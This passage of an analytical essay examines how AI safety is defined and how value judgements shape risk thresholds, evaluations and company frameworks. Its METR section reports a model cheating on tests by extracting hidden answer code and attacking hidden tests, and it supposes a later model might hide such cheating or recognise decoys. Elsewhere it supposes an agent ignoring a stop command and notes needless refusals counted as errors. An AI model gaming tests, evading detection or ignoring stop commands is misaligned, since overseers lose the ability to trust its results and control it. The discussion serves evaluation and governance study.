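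Supporters of a wider category argue that assessors who consider more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how one leads to another. They also argue that developers who write a safety case have to specify which harms they mean, why the remaining risk is acceptable, and to whom. Developers could leave this unstated when everyone assumed that safety meant avoiding physical injury.

Widening the category causes confusion and conflict. After the Bletchley summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". The technology journalist Reed Albergotti compared AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their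 jobs.

Albergotti's comparison shows when a narrow category works well. The American workplace safety agency can leave discrimination out of its work because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles it. If no agency did, a narrow definition of workplace safety would leave workers unprotected from discrimination. Similarly, whether AI safety can reasonably exclude a harm depends on whether another institution has the power and money to handle it.

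AI safety can cover many subjects without stretching the concept of safety. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026) covers critical infrastructure, people who work alongside robots, data labellers and content moderators, and the mining and energy that AI requires. Most AI safety researchers study a much narrower range, but much of what the report covers concerns workers and the environment, which safety engineers have long been concerned with.

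### What 383 papers were about

Another argument for a wide category is based on published research. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large research databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, they kept 383. They excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or had no lessons beyond one narrow application.

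The papers fell into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails on corrupted images or learns from wrongly labelled ones. Other groups covered poor monitoring, misspecified requirements, deliberate attacks and conditions that change over time. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included research on corrigibility, on agents that tamper with their own reward signals, and on extinction. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that only a very small fraction of the papers explicitly addressed extinction, and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

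Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making technology safe, and that the field should welcome people with many motives. They think that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers who do not share that concern, misleads the public about what the field does, and may turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. They still regard existential risk as an important subject.

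The review's results depend heavily on its sources and search methods. It left out forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophe appears, and its search ended on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Searching for "robust" also brings in many papers about noisy data. Silva and Oduro, who began with a narrower definition, classified much research of this kind as reliability. The review shows that many researchers who say they want safe AI are working on everyday failures, but it can't show that they ought to share a field with people who study extinction.

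The review also gives more support for widening the field to cover more engineering problems than for widening it to cover discrimination. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention bias among the field's concerns, but none of their eight types is specifically about discrimination, and the breadth they found is mainly in engineering problems.

### The case for a narrow category

Supporters of a narrow category can accept that all these harms matter and still want a separate name for the work on catastrophe, partly because that work may need different methods. A biased hiring tool doesn't try to hide its bias from an auditor, but an agent with aims of its own might behave well only during a test. Researchers who worry about such agents have to treat the model as a possible opponent, and few methods for auditing bias were designed for that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example of a shared cause is correct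 for hate speech and bomb instructions, but it doesn't extend to a model that deceives its testers.

Researchers often limit their work to a particular method. The literature review *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, excludes general work on AI ethics and governance unless it has a clear link to safety cases. Few people would object, because a review of safety cases needs a limit and is not meant to cover everything that matters about AI.

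Kasirzadeh answers the objection that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligence by pointing to aviation, where early inspections developed over decades into today's strict rules. But aviation improved partly because people could investigate crashes and apply what they learned. They might not have that chance if they permanently lost control of an AI system. Her argument is more persuasive about failures that people can recover from, including early and limited losses of control.

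A narrow category may also protect the limited attention given to problems such as keeping AI agents under control. Suppose a company has 50 safety staff, 40 working on content filters and 10 on control. A year later it has 80, with 75 on filters and 5 on control. The company can truthfully announce that its safety staff has grown by 60%, although the number working on control has halved. If "safety" meant only control, the company's figures would show that drop, but it could also dismiss everyone who deals with harassment and report no cuts to safety.

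Each side argues that the other's definition helps companies mislead people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a company could talk about future catastrophes while resisting rules on present harms. Fearnley and Habli report the opposite worry, that once safety covers many good qualities, a company can present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Breaking down safety claims by type of harm would help prevent both problems.

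Kasirzadeh accepts that talk of extinction can attract attention and funding, but thinks it is harmful when it crowds out other research or makes the public distrust AI governance. She expects visible short-term benefits to help sustain investment in work on long-term risks. That might happen, but a government that sees cars and chatbots become safer might equally conclude that it has dealt with AI safety.

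Christiano (2022), an alignment researcher, argues in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* for separating alignment from its use in controlling what chatbots say. He defines alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want, and cares about it mainly because he puts the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as extinction, at around 10–20%. Companies use the same techniques to make chatbots extremely inoffensive. He fears that people annoyed by these chatbots will see alignment as a kind of censorship and also oppose work on preventing catastrophe. In his view, solving alignment would let developers control whether a system produces sexual content or political opinions, but developers, their customers and legislators would still decide what it should produce.

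A reader of Christiano's post thought this backlash had already begun. Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data for its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the reader knew of at least one person who had responded by buying a powerful computer to retrain it. A safety measure that leads users to build their own models with no safeguards could make the more serious dangers worse, though one purchase is only anecdotal evidence that this is happening.

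Stephen Casper, replying to Christiano in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, agrees that the backlash is a danger but thinks that safety researchers provoke far more hostility by neglecting present harms. Several people outside the community had told him that they felt dismissed by it. He argues that present harms matter in themselves and that work on them produces reusable tools and laws. Making self-driving cars reliable, for example, would require better ways to detect unusual situations. A commenter on his post took the opposite view of the politics, writing that the people who build AI often regard critics of bias as scolds, so researchers worried about extinction might gain more influence by keeping their distance from those critics. Casper and the commenter both relied on their own impressions of who would be offended.

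The computer scientist Andrew Ng would replace the term "AI safety" with "responsible AI". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, Ng (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like a laptop, and that only its applications are safe or unsafe. His examples of harmful applications include deepfake pornography, misinformation and addictive products. But he accepts that an aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled and attentive pilot, because of how its makers built it. An agent that attacks systems its operator told it to leave alone is more like that aeroplane than a laptop, so Ng's exception may apply to the most capable AI systems.

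### Three cases

The table compares these definitions by applying them to three hypothetical failures: a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, a chatbot encourages a user's false belief that his neighbours are spying on him, and a coding agent keeps working after its operator tells it to stop. It shows whether each failure, or research on preventing it, would count as a matter of safety (or, in Christiano's case, of alignment).

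| Definition | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that deepens a delusion | Agent that ignores a stop command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering baseline (Fearnley and Habli) | no | if the psychological injury is severe | if it could harm health, property or the environment |
| Safety Conception (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | yes | yes | yes |
| Catastrophic Conception | no | rarely | as a possible early form of losing control |
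| Engineering Conception | if researchers use engineering methods | if researchers use engineering methods | if researchers use engineering methods |
| Alignment (Christiano) | if the designers did not want the bias | if the designers did not want this behaviour | if the designers wanted it to stop |

The agent example comes closest to something everyone would call a safety failure. Engineers have long fitted machines with emergency stops, and people who hold the Catastrophic Conception typically fear loss of control. The two groups would still disagree about why the failure matters. If the agent was only renaming files on a test computer, an engineer might see little risk, while someone worried about future systems might consider the failure the most important result of the year.

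Whether the chatbot case counts as a safety problem depends largely on the severity of the harm. Fearnley and Habli include trauma and other severe psychological injury in the engineering baseline, but list the worsening of mental health conditions as an example of vertical creep. The old definition would seem to cover a user who becomes so frightened that he needs hospital treatment, but not one who only feels more anxious. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would include research on both. Someone who holds the Catastrophic Conception might take an interest if the chatbot agreed with the user because its training had rewarded it for pleasing people, since a more powerful system with the same tendency could mislead its overseers.

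The definitions differ most on the hiring tool. It counts as a safety problem under the Safety Conception but not under the engineering baseline, because it injures nobody physically and threatens no catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want the field to include such problems, but their review would have excluded an audit of this one tool if the audit had no wider lessons. Under Christiano's definition, the tool is misaligned if it copied a prejudice from old hiring records against its designers' wishes, but aligned if they wanted to avoid hiring women, even though the harm is the same.

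Even under the Safety Conception, some research on the tool would remain outside the field. A project to reduce its bias would count as safety research, but a project on compensating the women it had already rejected might not. Before engineers can reduce the bias, someone has to decide what it means to treat the applicants equally.

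## Whether a safety problem can be specified without value judgements

Some critics of the technical view think every safety problem is like bias in a hiring tool, which nobody can specify without a value judgement. Defenders can answer that hiring bias is unusually contested, and that people with almost any values would consider a system unsafe if it helped someone start an epidemic.

Both sides are talking about sentences such as "this model is safe to release", which combine several judgements. Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent that might break into other people's computers. Before it can call the agent safe, it has to answer four questions:

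1. Which outcomes count as harm?
2. How likely are those outcomes?
3. How much evidence is enough to rely on that estimate?
4. What level of risk is tolerable?

Only the likelihood of harm is purely factual. How often the agent breaks into computers under stated conditions doesn't depend on anyone's values, although it may be hard to find out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules on dangerous capabilities, treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

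Deciding what counts as harm takes value judgements as well as facts. An investigator can establish that a break-in exposed 300 customer records, but whether that matters if nobody reads them, and how it compares with a day of lost work, are questions of value. OpenAI answers such questions by stipulating that harm is severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. No experiment could show that the line belongs at thousands of deaths rather than hundreds, or how much money should count the same as a life. OpenAI also tracks a capability most closely only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes capabilities whose harm would be slow and reversible, however large.

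Deciding how much risk is tolerable is also a value judgement, as Lowrance's definition of safety implies and the limit d on expected cost illustrated. Fearnley and Habli add that engineers have no universal standard for tolerable risk, because the criteria vary by industry and application. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a highly capable model, but this rule includes no numerical limit. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

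The amount of evidence needed looks more like a matter for statisticians. Philosophers of science have argued about it since the 1950s.

### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, claimed that scientists must make ethical judgements as part of doing science. He thought the usual arguments for this were weak. For instance, people use values when they choose which problems to study, but an opponent can say that this choice comes before the science begins. Rudner's own argument concerns accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is part of the scientific work itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

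Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because an error could kill someone. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

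Statistical conventions can hide this judgement. Researchers who use the common 5% significance level accept that they will detect an effect in about one in 20 cases where none exists. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and Rudner's reasoning became known as the argument from inductive risk.

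Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a doctor wants to give to a child and a vet wants to give to a pet monkey. The same probability that the batch is clean might be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis that the vaccine is clean therefore cannot suit both of them, whereas reporting the probability lets each make their own decision.

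Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He admitted that his own view had serious difficulties, since it requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability and doesn't resemble ordinary science, where physics textbooks state laws without attaching a probability to each. But he thought that even if these difficulties refuted his view, they would not vindicate Rudner's picture of the scientist as someone who accepts hypotheses once and for all.

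Jeffrey's reply works well when one number contains everything a decision-maker needs. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, objects that scientists make risky choices long before they have a number to report, when they choose a method, decide which data are sound and interpret the results. Her examples come from animal studies of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer. A pathologist in such a study may have to classify doubtful growths in rats' livers. If she counts them as cancer, she is more likely to exaggerate the danger, and if she ignores them, she is more likely to miss it. An official who later reads the final probability cannot tell how she classified each growth, and so cannot correct for her choices.

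Douglas doesn't want scientists to treat their wishes as evidence. The consequences of an error can help determine how much evidence they demand, but cannot make the hypothesis more or less likely to be true. She accepts that a better test, such as one with more animals, can reduce both false positives and false negatives. But for any given test, scientists can reduce one only by allowing more of the other.

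A similar choice affected a test of AI models' biological knowledge. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes 108 questions that ask a model to find the error in a laboratory protocol. The median expert scored 42%. OpenAI had earlier published a score of 43% for its o3 model with web browsing. It then did more to remove cases where the model might have found the answer online, and o3's score fell below the expert's. The revised figure is probably more accurate, but OpenAI still had to decide how hard to look for such cases, since removing too few exaggerates a model's ability and removing too many can make a dangerous model look harmless.

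### When to act on a possible danger

Under Jeffrey's division of labour, the decision-maker has a probability and must choose how to act. Jeffrey compares this to deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. Someone may be 80% sure that the ice will hold, but if it doesn't, she will fall all the way in. He applies the usual criterion of picking the option with the best expected result.

For a possibly dangerous AI model, let p be the probability that the danger is real. A developer that intervenes when there is no danger pays the cost of a false alarm, C_false alarm. A developer that does nothing when the danger is real pays the cost of a miss, C_miss. Assume for now that intervening prevents the whole loss. The expected cost of intervening is then (1 − p) × C_false alarm, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Intervening is better when

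*p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm,*

which rearranges to

*p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).*

With some invented costs, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Intervene when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |

Suppose two officials agree that there is a 5% chance that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. One thinks that missing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the other thinks it would be 99 times as bad. The first should let the release go ahead and the second should intervene. More testing would end their disagreement only if it moved their estimate below 1% or above 10%.

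Under this rule, "there is no proof that this is dangerous" is also a poor argument for doing nothing. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 2% chance of danger is enough to justify acting, even though it is far from proof. But a developer can't justify every precaution by saying that disaster can't be ruled out, because at a 0.5% chance the same ratio favours leaving the model alone.

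In practice, a developer can choose among several interventions. Suppose a missed danger still causes a loss of 99. Tighter controls prevent half of that loss, and stopping all work on the model prevents all of it. If the alarm is false, tighter controls cause a loss of 1 and stopping causes a loss of 20. Tighter controls then become better than doing nothing when the probability of danger reaches about 2%, and stopping becomes better than tighter controls only at about 28%. A danger can therefore be likely enough to justify restricting a model but not halting work on it.

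Sometimes nobody can give a credible value for p. For such cases, Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 99, following this rule means always intervening, however remote the danger. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic as a general policy, because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what people value and tries to take it away. He conceded that extreme caution is sometimes right but said nobody had explained when. His objection is weaker for an AI system that can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, since such a system does respond to what its testers are looking for.

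### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI has had to decide several times how much evidence should trigger its safeguards. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. A model meets this threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic training to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could provide this help.

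The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Experts who tried the agent found that it could do days of research in minutes, but they also found errors that could set back a partly experienced attacker by months. OpenAI was cautious mainly because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and improvements that might each look minor could together push a model past it.

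Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a social media post that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards, although he couldn't say for sure that it was dangerous (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later used the same reasoning for gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, commended the decision about ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need.

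OpenAI's wording fits Jeffrey's view better than Rudner's. The company decided to "treat" the launch as High capability, without claiming that the agent had that capability. Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti to make the same distinction, that a person can choose the action that would be right if a hypothesis were true without accepting that it is true. But OpenAI published neither a probability nor the downsides it had in mind, so outsiders cannot check whether they would have set the same threshold. Someone who thinks the company is too cautious, or not cautious enough, can't tell whether they disagree with its assessment of the biology or with its values.

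The next case moved faster. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. A model is at the Critical level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

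- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Whether a company "cannot rule out" a risk depends partly on how small a probability it would be willing to ignore, although the phrase sounds like a test result. Read literally, it would fit almost any model, since nobody can exclude a risk with complete certainty. OpenAI must have meant that the chance was too high to disregard, given the harm a mistake could cause.

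OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it had automatic monitors check the model's reasoning and actions wherever Astra worked as an agent. If a model has reached the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company thus tightened controls at one level of confidence and, at least on paper, would halt development only at a higher one. The invented costs above lead to the same pattern.

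On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

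This is strong evidence that Astra can do such things, and whether it can is a question of fact. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. Someone had to judge that success on those targets was enough to draw a conclusion about many others. That was probably sensible, because waiting for a much larger sample would have left a possibly Critical model under weaker rules. This reason concerns how bad a mistake would be, which is Rudner's point.

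OpenAI warned that its extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the checks could even affect tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A security engineer whose task stops halfway may leave a flaw unrepaired, so a false alarm can itself reduce safety. The engineer's employer bears that harm, while much of the harm from a missed attack would fall on the attack's victims. The threshold therefore depends on whose losses the company counts, as well as how large they are.

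Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and its first at the Critical level. Broad deployment is consistent with that level because the level describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, while the decision to release it also rests on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

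### Three scores for one model

The choices that Douglas describes can also determine a measurement that has nothing to do with harm. METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this from the model's results on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

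In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put attacks inside its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would judge its work. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

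| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Each treatment of cheating suits a different purpose. A manager deciding how long a task she can hand over should count cheating as failure, because she wouldn't get the work she asked for. Someone who wants to know what the model could achieve if it ignored the rules has a reason to count at least some cheating as success. Even then, 270 hours could be far too high, since stealing an answer may be much easier than working it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no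 data for several of the most informative long tasks, so this option is less neutral than it looks.

These time horizons measure the model's capability, not its safety. But they show that a scoring convention can matter more than the statistical uncertainty researchers usually report. The interval for METR's usual method ends at 40 hours, and a different rule about cheating gives a figure well outside it.

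METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones. It published every version, roughly as Jeffrey recommended, so readers can choose the figure that suits their purpose. This partly answers Douglas's worry about hidden choices. Publishing them helps less with decisions METR made run by run, such as whether a particular shortcut broke the rules, because readers cannot redo those without the records.

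### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A safety test can also give consistent results but measure something other than what its name suggests. In a 2024 study called *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues combined the scores of dozens of language models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of capability, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Several correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve its "safety" score just by training a more capable model. But on a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked more dangerous. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

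A more capable medical chatbot that recommends fewer wrong doses is safer in that respect, so the study's result doesn't show that the benchmarks failed to measure anything related to safety. The result is a better argument against crediting safety research with improvements that would have happened anyway. Whether developers should call such an improvement "safety progress" depends on what the label is for.

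The models in that study are now old, and evaluators have since run into other problems, one of which is that models get nearly perfect scores. In its 2025 system card, OpenAI reported that its standard test of forbidden content was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 on that test's requests for sexual content involving minors, but 0.854 in the same category on a newer, harder set of conversations modelled on real use. A company that published only the score from the older test would be telling the truth, but it would give readers a much better impression of the model.

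Both scores also depend on OpenAI's own definition. A language model grades each answer by whether it is "not unsafe" under the company's policy, so a perfect score means the grader found no violation of that policy. In a test of social bias, OpenAI's agent did worse than o3 on questions that contained enough information to answer, largely because it refused some of them. The scoring counts such refusals as mistakes, but someone who thinks needless refusals are harmless would score the same answers differently.

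The hardest problem is that a good result can have two explanations. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with honeypots, decoys that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. OpenAI reports that Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

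This may be a large improvement, but in June METR had explained why a result of this kind might worry it. It found the open cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because a company that could see such behaviour would probably also notice something worse. METR thought that if later models cheated much less openly, they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra may therefore have scored zero because it respects limits or because it recognised the decoys. Which explanation is correct is a question of fact, but METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot answer this kind of question, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Until someone has the answer, OpenAI and its customers have to act on one explanation or the other, and how suspicious they should be depends on how bad each mistake would be.

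### How far agreement can replace a neutral definition

The best reply from the technical side is that all of this is true but doesn't matter much. Doctors make a value judgement when they decide which blood pressure is high enough to treat, because they must weigh strokes against side effects. But a patient's blood pressure is still a fact, and few people would conclude that hypertension is merely a label. Similarly, once OpenAI has defined the Critical level, whether Astra can do what the definition describes is a factual question, and the company could get the answer wrong. Defenders can add that nearly everyone agrees some outcomes are terrible, and that people who all want to avoid an epidemic can start work without a neutral definition of harm.

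Under the threshold rule, people who agree on the probability of danger can agree on whether to intervene even when their values differ. Suppose three people think that missing a danger would be 100, 1,000 and 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Their thresholds for intervening are about 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%. If the probability of danger is 5%, all three should intervene. If it is 0.01%, only the third should. They have to settle whose values count only when the probability lies between their highest and lowest thresholds.

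The case for the technical view is strongest where a safeguard with few downsides could prevent a very large harm. For example, few people would object to testing a model on an isolated network if it can break into well-protected systems. Agreement is harder to reach when the intervention itself has large downsides. Someone who proposes to stop all work on advanced AI has to count lost medicines and other benefits among the harms of a false alarm. Two people who agree that an epidemic would be terrible might still weigh these harms differently. If one thinks that missing a real danger is three times as bad as a false alarm, they would support stopping when the probability of disaster is above 25%. If the other thinks it is a thousand times as bad, their threshold would be about 0.1%.

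Agreement about values also has to come early enough to guide the measurement. Evaluators often discover a value choice only when a model does something unexpected, whereas the technical reply assumes that people fix the values before they collect the facts. METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure, but it still had to decide what to do when cheating was common enough to dominate the result. A developer can write its scoring rules down in advance and publish results under more than one of them, so that people who might disagree can see the remaining judgements and recalculate the results.

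None of this helps much with the hiring tool. A threshold rule deals with uncertain dangers, but an auditor may be certain that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. Employers and applicants can accept every figure in the audit and still disagree about how the tool should treat each applicant, or how much accuracy an employer should give up to make it fairer. Better evidence helps resolve disagreements about what will happen, but here they already agree about that.

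## How AI companies and news coverage change what counts as safety

AI companies release models before everyone agrees about fairness or tolerable risk. Many publish their own answers in a frontier safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and sets out what it does when a model has them. Finding a listed capability can delay a release. Another team may work on an unlisted danger, but a bad result there doesn't trigger the framework's safeguards.

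If these lists depend on how dangerous each capability is, a company should add a capability when the evidence of harm grows and remove it when the evidence weakens. Companies with similar models should also have similar lists. If the lists depend on each company's circumstances, changes should coincide with new laws, lawsuits or bad publicity, and companies may treat the same danger differently. Companies revise their lists often enough to test these two explanations. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* shows four versions between May 2024 and April 2026.

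### OpenAI drops persuasion

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the original categories, from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead address persuasion by relying on its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

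OpenAI said it removed persuasion because persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability only if testers can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021. Persuasion fits these criteria badly. Governments ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021, and a campaign that slowly erodes trust in elections has no death toll to compare with OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths. But OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same document that removed persuasion, so the poor fit is weak evidence that the company based its decision on how dangerous persuasion is.

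According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion risk even though its recent models had already risen to "medium" risk in that category. The same update abolished the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said it had not used in its operational work.

OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear weapons as a risk, partly because nobody can fully study such work outside a classified setting, but it kept them as a "research category", which commits the company to developing better tests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion as a research category. He had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the best things about the first version, because other companies' frameworks left it out.

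OpenAI also argued, in line with the system view of safety, that many problems of AI persuasion need societal solutions, and said it was supporting state bills on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. As with phishing emails, looking for misuse, such as networks of fake accounts, may work better than testing the model. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. OpenAI's argument is a good reason to add defences outside the model, but a weaker reason to stop testing what each new model can do, since the people who run those defences would want to know.

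### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Five months later, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. On 22 September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" (the company's term for a danger threshold) for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and doing so could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

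Flynn and colleagues said that the addition built on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. They did not cite a new incident or a newly dangerous model. Asked how Google was limiting the danger, a representative said the company had developed new evaluations, some with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

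Google DeepMind's category is narrower than the one OpenAI dropped. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) separates manipulation from rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest. Under this distinction, a chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit by explaining the health risks isn't manipulative. Even so, the two companies reached opposite decisions about closely related dangers while building similar general-purpose models and with access to the same research.

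Six months after the company added the category, King published detailed results from nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers first recorded each person's attitude, then randomly assigned people to receive information without AI, talk to a model with a persuasive goal, or talk to a model explicitly told to manipulate them. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave people a chance to act, for instance by choosing simulated investments. The models used manipulative tactics most when the researchers told them to. They were least effective on health topics, where the researchers tested which dietary supplements people preferred.

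Success on one topic did not predict success on another, so a single threshold is hard to apply. If a model can talk people into bad investments but can't change which supplements they choose, whether it seems dangerous depends on which topics the testers picked. King also warns that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to catch less extreme risks earlier. The framework has these levels for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. A model that reaches no level automatically counts as posing an acceptable risk. A model that is good at manipulation but below the critical level therefore counts as acceptable, while a model with moderately dangerous knowledge of weapons might need extra safeguards. The company says it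 may add more tracked levels as it understands the threats better.

### Manipulation returns to OpenAI

OpenAI brought manipulation back on 28 May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The same four appear in a sample framework that METR based mainly on a draft of the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) presented its framework as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach. The law therefore explains the return of manipulation much better than any new discovery about persuasion does.

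The new document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose a covert campaign written with a model's help set off a riot that killed 60 people. OpenAI would count this as severe under the new document but as far too small to be severe under its other framework.

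So far the change of label has had little visible effect on testing. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk levels for it, although it sets three for each of the other categories. It still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

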